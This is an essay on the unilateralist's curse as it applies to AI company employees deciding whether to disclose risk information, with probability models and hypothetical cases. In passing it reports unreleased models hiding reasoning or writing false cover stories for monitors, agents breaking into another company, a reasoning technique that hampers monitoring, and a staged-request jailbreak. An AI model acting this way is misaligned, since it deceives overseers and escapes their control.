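# The unilateralist's curse and disclosure decisions by AI company employees

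## The problem: many people who could each disclose alone

The unilateralist's curse affects groups in which any member can take some action without the others' agreement. If the members disagree about whether the action would do good, the most optimistic one goes ahead, so the group acts too often even when everyone means well. Employees of AI companies face this problem because many of them know things about the risks of their employers' systems that the public does not, and any one of them can tell a regulator or a journalist without consulting the others.

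In a hypothetical case, an AI company tests whether users could get its unreleased model to help them break into computer networks. It finds that a certain way of building up a request gets past the model's refusals almost every time. Five employees know about this failure and the method that causes it. Each considers telling someone outside the company. Four conclude that this would do more harm than good, because the same method probably works on models already in public use, and criminals would learn it too. The fifth thinks it would do more good than harm, because outsiders could press the company to fix the model before selling it. The fifth talks to a reporter, and the other four learn of it from the news the next morning.

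Four of the five people in the example wanted silence, but the information was disclosed anyway because it took only one person to disclose it. All five had the same facts and differed only in how they weighed them. None of them was greedy, careless or out for revenge.

Now suppose that the four are right and the disclosure does harm. Each employee's estimate of its value is somewhat too high or too low. Those who underestimate it do no damage because they stay silent, but anyone who overestimates it by enough will disclose. The more people hold the information, the more likely it is that at least one of them will overestimate by that much. A group of careful people can therefore be likely to make a mistake that each of them would rarely make alone. The likelihood depends on the size of the group and how widely its members' estimates vary.

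If the disclosure would do good, the same mechanism is harmless or even useful, because one employee who sees its value can release the information even when the other four are too cautious. The curse is a tendency, across many such cases, for someone to disclose when doing so is a mistake, so it can't be used to judge whether the fifth employee is right in any single case.

### Where the argument comes from

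Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named the problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The journal version is *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Both versions open with a group of scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help people build defences against a weapon made from the virus, but it might also help someone build that weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

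The paper also gives a lighter case, in which a player tells the coach about the team's surprise party, and a larger one, in which one nation out of twenty decides to cool the planet by spraying aerosols. The stakes differ greatly, but all three cases have the same structure. Bostrom and colleagues trace it to auctions, where economists have long known of a "winner's curse". Each bidder estimates what an object is worth, and the highest estimate wins. That estimate is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay. When each of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone, the highest estimate of its value likewise determines whether it happens.

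The curse arises in the model even though every agent aims at the common good and none has a built-in bias for or against acting. The argument is uncomfortable for conscientious people because someone can examine their motives, find them good, and still be the one whose estimate of the value of acting was too high.

Among Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the closest to the situation of AI employees is that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War. Most of his peers with clearance to read them presumably did not think a leak would serve the common good. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case as a possible objection to their own advice, since many people are glad that he acted. None of their examples involves an AI company, so applying the argument to one is an inference, and it holds only so far as the employees' situation resembles that of the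 scientists.

### Insiders and what they know

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI company who holds non-public information that bears on risk. The definition includes former staff because they still have what they learned at the company. In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. That figure covers only people who came forward, so it does not measure how many others knew and kept quiet.

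Disclosure means passing such information to anyone the company has not authorised to receive it. This includes posting it on social media, giving it to a newspaper in an interview, or telling a friend at a rival laboratory. It also includes reporting it confidentially to a regulator or other government office, even where the law protects the person who makes the report. A complaint through the company's own hotline does not count as disclosure.

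The best-known account of what AI company insiders know is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former employees signed in June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how high the risk of various kinds of harm is. They also wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signatories were arguing for their own freedom to speak, so there is reason to read the letter as advocacy, but few people would dispute that a company knows more about its unreleased systems than outsiders do.

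*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, including some that hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the humans who monitor it. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others think the companies should stop training new models altogether. Reporting based on anonymous sources cannot establish how common each view is, but it indicates that the two conditions of the five-employee example, shared knowledge and honest disagreement about what to do, exist in real companies among many more than five people.

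Some of what insiders know is about a company's conduct rather than its technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. Such a release may clearly pose a risk without breaking any law, so an employee who sees it may have nothing illegal to report.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, sorted insider knowledge by how freely people should be able to share it. He put personal opinions and facts already public at one end, and trade secrets, meaning knowledge of how internal systems work that would let another organisation copy them, at the other. He placed a broad class of confidential information between them, such as internal discussions and details of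 safety systems that give no competitive advantage.

Saunders's sorting is useful, but it follows commercial value more closely than danger. The method that defeated the model in the five-employee example falls in the middle class because it would not help a rival copy anything, even though it is the part that the four employees are afraid of.

### Why true information can be dangerous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) collects exceptions to the usual assumption that spreading more true information is better and that anyone who wants to withhold it must justify doing so. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term doesn't cover harm from false information.

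Several of Bostrom's types apply to the failed safety test. The exact wording of the requests that broke the model is a data hazard, meaning specific content that someone could use as it stands, like the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without such detail. If a reporter writes only that requests built up in stages get past the model's refusals, a capable attacker may work out the rest. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough to make people look for a way to do it. Even facts already in print can create an attention hazard, because a would-be attacker has many possible methods to choose from and a front-page story about one of them shortens the search.

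Leaving out the method would remove the data hazard from the fifth employee's disclosure, but it would only reduce the other hazards. Secrecy can also be dangerous. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is worth having. He also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the harm.

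Conjecture, an AI company, published its internal policy on information hazards, which it adopted partly out of concern that leaked knowledge could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). On that view, an insider who revealed a training technique could do harm because other laboratories would use it, even if no criminal ever would.

### Two worries that pull apart

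The lone discloser may be the person who is mistaken. The fifth employee has no facts that the other four lack, so they disagree only in judgment, and the other four also judged carefully. Someone who has overestimated the value of a disclosure feels just as certain as someone who has judged it correctly. The fifth employee also cannot take the information back once a newspaper has printed it. Bostrom and colleagues concluded that people in such a position should act alone less often than they would if they followed only their own judgment, a rule they called the principle of conformity. Executives also fear that a general licence to speak would let staff give away trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls that fear justified.

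The other worry is that an employer who calls a disclosure too dangerous may be protecting itself. When a company makes a hazard judgment, a decision that some information is too dangerous to disclose, it is judging facts that could reduce its sales, drive away investors or damage its reputation. The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* states that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and Saunders added that corporate leaders have an incentive to minimise or silence problems that would hurt the company's reputation. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

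The companies dispute this. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills about new safety requirements that could slow the release of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models as well as their release, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The Anthropic spokesperson also pointed to delays in the first stage of training a recent model, which allowed for more security. Neither answer covers what employees may tell outsiders, and a company that is cautious about training and releasing a model may still prefer to keep the model's test results private. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, the company cited a breach of trust, while the researchers said corporate interests had been put before safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*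 (2026).

The employer's claim is hard to check because the same document often poses a danger to both the public and the company. A report on the failed test would teach attackers something and embarrass the firm. Bostrom counts both as information hazards. His list includes the risk that a competitor gains from what it learns and the risk that embarrassing facts damage a reputation. He notes that even a criminal faces an information hazard when the police might learn where he is hiding. So an executive can sincerely call a disclosure hazardous without saying who would suffer from it. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

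The obvious remedy for each worry makes the other worse. To guard against one person's error, the fifth employee could defer to others. But the natural candidates are the company, its rules and four colleagues on its payroll, and all of these may lean towards silence for reasons unrelated to public safety. Insiders could guard against the employer's self-interest by trusting their own judgment, but the curse arises when each person does that. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged part of this difficulty when they conceded that a rule of deferring to existing institutions may sometimes mean deferring to biased ones.

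How strong is the curse when five people hold the information, or fifty? Does it apply to a confidential report to a regulator as well as a leak to the press? Should an employee who wants to disclose defer to four colleagues who don't, to company policy or to the law, and does the answer change if the company profits from silence? The curse also matters less if fear of dismissal already keeps most insiders quieter than they should be, which is partly an empirical question. If neither the lone employee nor the employer is a good judge, could someone outside the company judge better, and what would that person need to know?

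## How the curse works, with numbers

Bostrom and colleagues give a short formula that combines the size of the group, the harm of the disclosure and the spread of people's estimates. Under its assumptions, five people are enough to make a harmful disclosure likely. The formula also applies to a group the size of a company.

### From one person's error to the group's

Suppose N insiders know the same thing and each could disclose it alone. The disclosure has a true value, V*, which is positive if it would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody can observe V*, so each insider estimates it and discloses if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V* plus a random error. The errors are independent, meaning that knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and each is as likely to be positive as negative.

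The numbers below assume that insiders' errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. One unit is therefore the typical size of a careful insider's error, and about two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. The harm from a disclosure with V* = −1 is about as large as that typical error. The unit doesn't stand for a fixed number of lives or dollars. If better evidence halved everyone's errors, the same disclosure would move from −1 to −2, although it would do no more harm.

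If disclosing the failed safety test would do one unit of harm (V* = −1), an insider discloses by mistake only when his or her error is above +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. Four insiders keep the secret only if all four judge correctly, and the chance of that is 0.8413⁴, or 50.1%. The chance that at least one discloses is therefore 49.9%, which Bostrom and colleagues round to "passing 50%". With five insiders it rises to 57.8%, so somebody will probably disclose the test even though each insider has an 84.1% chance of judging correctly.

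To write this for any case, let F(x) be the chance that an error is smaller than x. One insider stays silent about a harmful disclosure with probability F(−V*), and all N stay silent with that probability raised to the power N. The chance that at least one person discloses is therefore:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

As N grows, P approaches 1, as Bostrom and colleagues prove in the working paper. They note an exception when errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it, because then nobody misjudges badly enough to act. Normally distributed errors have no such limit, so with enough people a mistake always becomes likely.

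When disclosure would be helpful (V* = +1), a single insider wrongly stays silent 15.9% of the time. With five insiders, nobody discloses only if all five make that mistake, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. Adding insiders therefore nearly eliminates the risk that helpful information stays secret, but steadily raises the risk of harmful disclosure.

The expected loss is the chance of disclosure multiplied by the harm. For five people, it is largest when V* is close to −1, at about 0.58 units. Slightly harmful disclosures nearly always happen but do little damage, while disastrous ones rarely happen because few people would misjudge them so badly. With 100 people, the largest expected loss is about 1.8 units, at a V* of about −2, so larger groups make both more mistakes and worse ones.

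### From five people to a thousand

Bostrom and colleagues work most of their example with five people. At an AI company, a test result posted on an internal channel might reach hundreds. The same formula gives these chances that at least one person makes a harmful disclosure:

| True value (V*) | 1 insider | 10 insiders | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 82% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
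| −2 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |

At V* = −2, any one insider would judge correctly about 98% of the time, but if 100 insiders know, the information comes out about 90% of the time. At V* = −3, a single person errs about once in 740 cases, but a group of 1,000 still produces a disclosure about three times in four. The chance of a mistaken disclosure reaches 50% with about four people at V* = −1, 30 at −2 and 513 at −3.

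Given these numbers, a company has an honest reason to limit who knows about a dangerous finding. Cutting the group from 100 people to ten lowers the risk of a harmful disclosure at V* = −2 from 90% to 21%. In the model, ten people would still hardly ever miss a disclosure that does real good, assuming all ten would speak up whenever they thought it right.

The table also depends heavily on the assumption that insiders' errors are independent. Insiders at one company read the same internal reports and often share a view of the risks, so they will have some errors in common. If half the variance of each person's error comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of 100 insiders discloses at V* = −2 falls from 90% to about 38%. If all the error were shared, 100 insiders would be no more likely to make the mistake than one. Real groups lie somewhere between fully independent and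 fully shared error. Without a measurement of how widely AI insiders' estimates differ, nobody can tell which row of the table applies to a real disclosure, so the percentages are a better guide to how the risk grows than to its actual size.

None of these mistakes comes from selfishness or a bias towards disclosure. Such a bias would cause further harm, but Bostrom and colleagues treat it as a separate problem because it could mislead even someone who was the only person with the information.

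A tendency towards silence has the opposite effect. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse would usefully offset such pessimism in some cases, though they think this may be rare. The tendency wouldn't remove the curse, because the chance of a mistaken disclosure would still grow with the number of people who could disclose.

### Auctions and juries

The same statistics first attracted attention in the oil industry. In the 1950s and 1960s, oil companies bid for the right to drill at sites in the Gulf of Mexico. Engineers at Atlantic Richfield noticed that when their company won, it usually found less oil than it had hoped. Its winning bids were not a random sample of all its bids, because it won where its geologists had been especially optimistic (Thaler and Imas, 2025, *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*). In the same way,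 the disclosures that insiders make are not a random sample of the ones they consider.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment that isolates the effect. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students at Boston University bid on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students undervalued the jars on average, with a mean estimate of $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, and the typical winner lost about $2. Similarly, a cautious workforce isn't necessarily safe from the curse, because the most optimistic employee may overvalue a disclosure even if the typical employee undervalues it.

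Thaler says a winner can be cursed in two ways, by losing money outright or by making a smaller profit than expected. Similarly, a disclosure can do net harm, and one that helps will tend to help less than the insider predicted, because the people who disclose are mostly those with high estimates. An oil company that overpays loses its own money and can study its accounts afterwards, whereas the harm from a mistaken disclosure falls largely on other people, and the insider may never find out how large it was.

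Larger groups usually make wiser decisions. The best-known statement of this idea is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. As the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* sets out, the theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters' errors are independent. Under those assumptions, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is more reliable than one person's judgment, and it becomes more reliable as the group grows.

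Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as, in a sense, the obverse of this theorem. As the number of people grows, the average of their estimates gets closer to the truth, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but the highest estimate gets further from it. With five people, the average is typically off by about 0.45 units, while the highest estimate is too high by 1.16 units on average. With 100 people, those figures are 0.1 and 2.5. When one person is enough to disclose, the outcome depends on the highest estimate. At V* = −1, a majority of five would wrongly favour disclosure about 3% of the time, but at least one of the five would do so 57.8% of the time.

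In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' independence and competence are in tension. They accept that larger groups are more reliable, but regard the conclusion that huge groups are infallible as an artifact of unjustified premises. The near-certainty in the right-hand column of the table is doubtful for the same reason, because it also depends on assuming that a thousand people err independently.

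### What a careful person can do alone

A bidder who understands the winner's curse bids less than their own estimate, which economists call bid shading. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, similarly recommends that people who could each start a project alone mark down their estimates of its benefits. He thinks institutions often catch individual errors before they do much damage, but he names future AI as a field that needs extra caution because it lacks this protection.

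How large should the markdown be? Bostrom and colleagues advise each person to estimate the value of acting on the supposition that he or she is the most optimistic member of the group. The reason is that one insider's choice makes no difference if someone else is going to disclose anyway. It matters only when everyone else stays silent, and in that case everyone else's estimate was presumably lower. In symbols, if "win" means being the person whose decision settles the matter, Bayes' rule gives:

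P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win)

The left side is what the insider should believe about V* after accounting for the others' silence. P(V*) is what the insider believed at the start. The insider should disclose only if the expected value of V*, calculated from the left side, is still positive.

Bostrom and colleagues turn this into a threshold, T, for how good a disclosure must look before an insider makes it. They assume that the values of possible disclosures are themselves normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so half would do good and half would do harm. Errors also have a standard deviation of 1. Everyone knows these facts, that the errors are independent, and that the others are using the same threshold. The best threshold maximizes the average of V* × (1 − F(T − V*)^N), which is each disclosure's value, V*, weighted by the chance that at least one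 of N people's estimates is above T. It is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

The case of two people shows where such a number comes from. An insider whose estimate is 0.54 should first halve it to 0.27, because the estimate is half noise and the starting expectation was zero. If nobody else knew, 0.27 would be reason enough to disclose. But a second insider also knows, and that person's silence would mean that their estimate was below 0.54. That evidence lowers the expected value to zero, so at exactly 0.54 the first insider can expect no gain or loss from disclosing. At any lower estimate, it is better to stay silent.

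Four insiders who adopt a threshold of 1 do much better than four who act on any estimate above zero. At V* = −1, the chance of a mistaken disclosure falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. The chance of a helpful disclosure at V* = +1 also falls, from almost certain to 94%, but that loss is small next to the gain. If all four insiders already underestimated the value of every disclosure by one unit, acting on any estimate above zero would have the same effect as a threshold of 1, and raising the threshold further would do harm.

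These thresholds also depend on the assumption that good and bad disclosures are equally common. If most of the disclosures that insiders seriously consider are good, every threshold falls, and someone who is the only person who knows should sometimes disclose even when their estimate is slightly below zero.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when people share the same goals, have the same chance of seeing any piece of evidence and can't communicate, none of them can do better by departing alone from the best rule for all of them to follow. An insider in that position would therefore not do better by ignoring the threshold while everyone else kept to it.

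But the right threshold depends on what the others actually do. If the second of two insiders ignores the curse and discloses on any estimate above zero, their silence is stronger evidence against disclosure, and the first insider's threshold should rise from 0.54 to about 0.84. If the second would never disclose, perhaps for fear of dismissal, their silence is not evidence and the first insider's threshold should drop to zero.

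The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse applies only to people who act naively on their own impressions. It borrows its reasoning from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), a study of juries that must be unanimous. A juror's vote to convict changes the verdict only if all the others also vote to convict, so a juror who thinks strategically may vote to convict despite private doubts.

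In the post's version, each person receives a good-or-bad signal that is right 75% of the time. If 15 people have such signals, each should act on a good one only about 15% of the time. The chance that somebody takes a harmful action is then about 43%, compared with almost 99% if all 15 simply follow their signals. As the group grows, the chance levels off at about 42%. This refines the curse more than it refutes it, since a 42% error rate is still poor, as the post acknowledges. Acting at random also seems a strange way to decide a matter of conscience, but the post recommends it only because the signal is so crude. People who can tell a strong case for disclosure from a weak one can use a threshold instead.

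### Whether people can do the calculation

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this in practice. They write that humans only approximate ideal reasoners and that the value of a real action is rarely a single number that people can compare. They conclude that the method "might typically be infeasible" and turn to rules that are less demanding for the individual, such as voting.

Experiments on auctions mostly support their doubt. Thaler reports work by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which small groups of bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted. In groups of six or seven, bidders lost 88 cents per auction where theory predicted a profit of $4.68. They bid more aggressively as the group grew, when they should have become more cautious. Kagel, Levin and Douglas Dyer also tested managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, and found that they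 did no better than students. The researchers suggested that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their own trade, which did not help in an unfamiliar setting. Likewise, a safety researcher's skill at judging models may not help them judge how far to discount an estimate.

Practice doesn't reliably fix the problem either, and an insider will seldom get any. In another experiment that Thaler describes, 69 business students had to bid for a company whose owners knew its value and would sell only if the bid was at least that high. The company was worth 50% more to the buyer than to its owners. But because the owners accepted only when the company was worth no more to them than the bid, any positive bid lost money on average, and the best choice was not to bid. The students played 20 rounds with real money and saw the result after each one, but only five of them learned to bid a dollar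 or less.

Some evidence, however, suggests that people can sometimes reason about the situations in which their choice would be decisive. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people, sometimes requiring a unanimous vote to convict. Under that rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The insider's problem is also simpler than the bidder's in one respect. More rivals give a bidder a reason to bid less, because of the winner's curse, and a reason to bid more, because winning is harder. An insider has no auction to win, so if everyone is acting for the common good, a larger group is only a reason for more caution. People can probably learn to be more cautious in larger groups, but they are unlikely to work out how much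 more cautious to be without help.

### When an insider does not know how many others know

Even a perfect reasoner needs a value for N, and an insider often won't have one. An employee may know who attended the meeting where a colleague presented a result, but not who read the notes, who heard about it over lunch, or which former staff remember it. Asking around could spread the information in question.

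Under the same assumptions as before, the best threshold is about 1.5 for ten insiders and about 2.5 for 100. Misjudging the number of insiders can lead to harmful disclosures or prevent helpful ones. Suppose that 100 people know about a harmful disclosure with V* = −1, but each believes that only four do and sets the threshold at 1. The chance that at least one of them discloses is then 90%. Now suppose that only four people know about a helpful disclosure with V* = +1, but each believes that 100 do and sets the threshold at 2.5. The chance that at least one of them discloses is then only 24%, compared with 94% at the right threshold.

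An insider who is unsure of N can assign a probability to each possible value and choose the threshold that does best on average. According to the working paper, the model allows for this but becomes far more complex. The resulting threshold is a compromise, too high if few people know and too low if many do. A rough guess, such as whether N is closer to a handful or a hundred, still gives the insider most of what the calculation requires, because the threshold rises slowly. Going from ten people to 100 raises it by only about one unit.

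When estimating the size of the group, an insider should also count only the people who could disclose and would do so if the case looked strong enough to them, rather than everyone who knows. If a hundred employees have read the same test report but 95 of them would never speak to an outsider, the insider should set a threshold for a group of five.

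## Which insider disclosures the argument covers

Some disclosures by AI company employees match the assumptions behind the curse closely, and others hardly match them at all. Five conditions, most of them explicit in the model that Bostrom and colleagues built, make the curse strong:

1. Several people could each release the information without the others' help.
2. All of them aim at the common good.
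3. The release would do the same good or harm whoever made it.
4. Their errors in judging its value are independent.
5. One release is enough, and nobody can take it back.

If only one person could release the information, there is no group effect. If some people would act for money or revenge, the group will release too much for a different reason, and asking its well-meaning members to hold back won't help. Errors that colleagues share weaken the curse but don't remove it. Bostrom and colleagues think the curse is stronger when nobody can undo the action, but a milder form remains when somebody can, because people waste effort undoing mistakes and some harm may happen before anyone notices.

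The third condition, that a release has the same effect whoever makes it, is easy to overlook. In the model, every insider estimates the same number, V*, so the highest estimate is probably too high. If the effect depends on who makes the release, the insiders are estimating different numbers, and the person with the highest estimate may be the one whose release would do the most good.

### Three disclosures compared

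Three hypothetical cases illustrate different kinds of insider disclosure. In the first, thirty engineers know a training method that makes a model far better at breaking into computer networks, and one of them is thinking about posting it online. In the second, a company reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests in a safety test, but the internal log, which six people have seen, shows 80%. In the third, an employee writes under her own name that her company's work is too risky to continue, without revealing anything confidential.

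| Condition | Training method | Misreported test | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people could release it alone | Yes, if each knows the whole method | Yes, but few could prove it | Yes |
| All aim at the common good | Mostly, though rivals might pay for it | Doubtful, since some may have taken part | Mostly |
| Same value whoever releases it | Yes | Partly | No |
| Independent errors | Partly | Partly, and people can check the facts | No, because speakers respond to each other |
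| One release is enough and final | Yes | Partly | No |

The argument applies closely to the training method because one post is enough to make it public, a description of it is equally useful to a rival laboratory whoever posted it, and nobody can take it back once people have copied it. The argument applies less closely if the company divides up the knowledge. If each engineer understands only one part, far fewer than thirty people could give away the whole method.

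Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case from the Cold War. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa get the bomb, but thought the benefit was greater. The article would have been just as useful to a weapons programme whoever had written it.

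The argument fits the misreported test less well. All six people could describe what they saw, but outsiders would have little reason to believe someone who couldn't produce the log or explain the test. The engineer who ran the test would therefore do more good by coming forward than a colleague who had glanced at the results. Whoever wrote the false figure also has a reason to prefer silence. If the accusation is wrong, the company can publish the log or let an auditor repeat the test, though its reputation may take time to recover.

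The curse can still operate here. Suppose the two figures differ because the company used two defensible scoring rules. Five people work this out, but the sixth, the most suspicious, calls a reporter. The sixth person is wrong about a fact, and talking to the colleague who did the scoring would have corrected the mistake. The thirty engineers could not learn from any single conversation whether publishing the training method does more good than harm.

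The argument hardly covers an employee's public opinion. Such an opinion is barely a disclosure, since she passes on no confidential information, although readers may take her alarm as a hint about what she has seen. Its effect also depends heavily on who she is. In September 2026 Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was "deeply worried" about a decline in developers' ability to monitor models' reasoning, as the technology site The Stack reported. Much of what he said was already in OpenAI's documents. His post carried weight because he worked on the problem there, and the same post from an anonymous account would probably have attracted little notice.

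Timing also matters. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. He resigned days after METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, reported on an attack in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* said that Coxon's post "broke containment" and that well-known musicians were among those who shared it. The public had just learned of a real incident, so nobody can tell how far the post would have spread a year earlier.

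Whether the argument covers a disclosure also depends on how many people join in. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI developers signed a petition asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development. One signature would have had almost no effect. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of employees at the leading laboratories, according to the newsletter thezvi.

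When a warning works only if many people join, individual errors are unlikely to make a harmful one succeed. Suppose a warning would do harm (V* = −1) and changes policy only if 30 of 100 employees sign. Each employee has a 15.9% chance of wrongly favouring signing, so about 16 would sign on average. If their errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is about 3 in 10,000. If any one of them could change policy alone, the change would be almost certain. For warnings that need many signatures, the greater risk is that too few people speak, especially if each waits for the others.

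A related distortion does affect opinions. If only the most alarmed employees speak, the public will overestimate how worried insiders are. But listeners can correct for this by asking how many others agree, or by commissioning a survey. Wang's percentage helps with this, though it is a guess and employees who didn't sign may have had reasons other than disagreement.

### Who gains from the information

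Whether a disclosure is harmful at all depends on who can use the information and for what. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined this for published AI research. Publication can help people who want to misuse a technology and also people who want to prevent misuse, and its value for security is the difference between the two. They were writing about researchers who decide whether to publish their own work, so extending their framework to insiders is an inference. In the notation used so far, it gives roughly:

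V* = harm that defenders and regulators prevent − harm that misusers cause

Both terms measure only the difference the disclosure makes. An attacker who already knows the method gains nothing from reading about it, and neither does a company that is already working on a fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect disclosure to have the largest effect on people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on the information. Almost anyone could copy the exact requests that broke the model in the five-employee example. Only an organisation with a lot of computing power could use the training method, and the strongest laboratories might discover it themselves, so publishing it would mostly help the organisations just behind them.

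The benefit to defenders depends on whether a remedy exists and how easily it spreads. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and deliver the fix through automatic updates. This is a good reason to publish such flaws after giving the software's maker time to respond. Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can change the habit they exploited, which is that people recognise each other by voice.

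Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits of this sort. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their 2020 paper contains no measured rates, so it gives reason to take the risk seriously but can't show that most insider disclosures would do harm.

In the case of the failed safety test, V* can depend on whether the method works on models that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter that protects every user at once, but nobody can do this for downloaded copies. If the method works only on hosted models, disclosure might do good by pressing those companies to act. If it also works on downloaded models, disclosure could give attackers a tool that nobody can block. The five employees could test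 which is true before debating anything else.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave benefits other than security out of their framework, although their conclusion mentions that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories accountable for the ethics and safety of their projects. In the case of the misreported test, accountability is most of the benefit, so an insider who asked only whether the log would help attackers or defenders would undervalue disclosing it.

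They also recommend comparing different forms of disclosure, since the result depends on what people share, with whom and when. The log of the misreported test may contain the requests that succeeded. Publishing the full log would expose the false figure but also give attackers working examples, while publishing only the two percentages would expose the figure with much less risk. An insider should therefore estimate V* for a particular document and audience rather than for the information in general.

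### A warning tied to a technical secret

Removing the dangerous part isn't always so easy. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that could improve its performance but also make its reasoning harder to monitor. Perfil's *OpenAI despidió a tres investigadores* attributes the report to one source familiar with Astra's development. OpenAI disputed the report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called it "confused", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* pointed out that he didn't deny OpenAI had used the technique.

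Many current models write out intermediate steps as they work on a problem. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and developers check them for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. The report contained a safety fact, that people might be able to read less of Astra's reasoning, and a technical fact, that a leading company had chosen a particular kind of design for its main model.

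The technical fact could do harm even if no criminal used it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, reported that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the approach and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". Shevlane and Dafoe allow for this kind of harm in an appendix that replaces attackers with people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of its risks.

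Pachocki thought the coverage itself could set off such a race. In a post quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He had an interest in discrediting the story, but the mechanism he described is plausible. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* condemned the technique as a new ladder of capabilities "that anyone can climb". A regulator would take that as a warning, but it might also encourage a rival company to use the technique.

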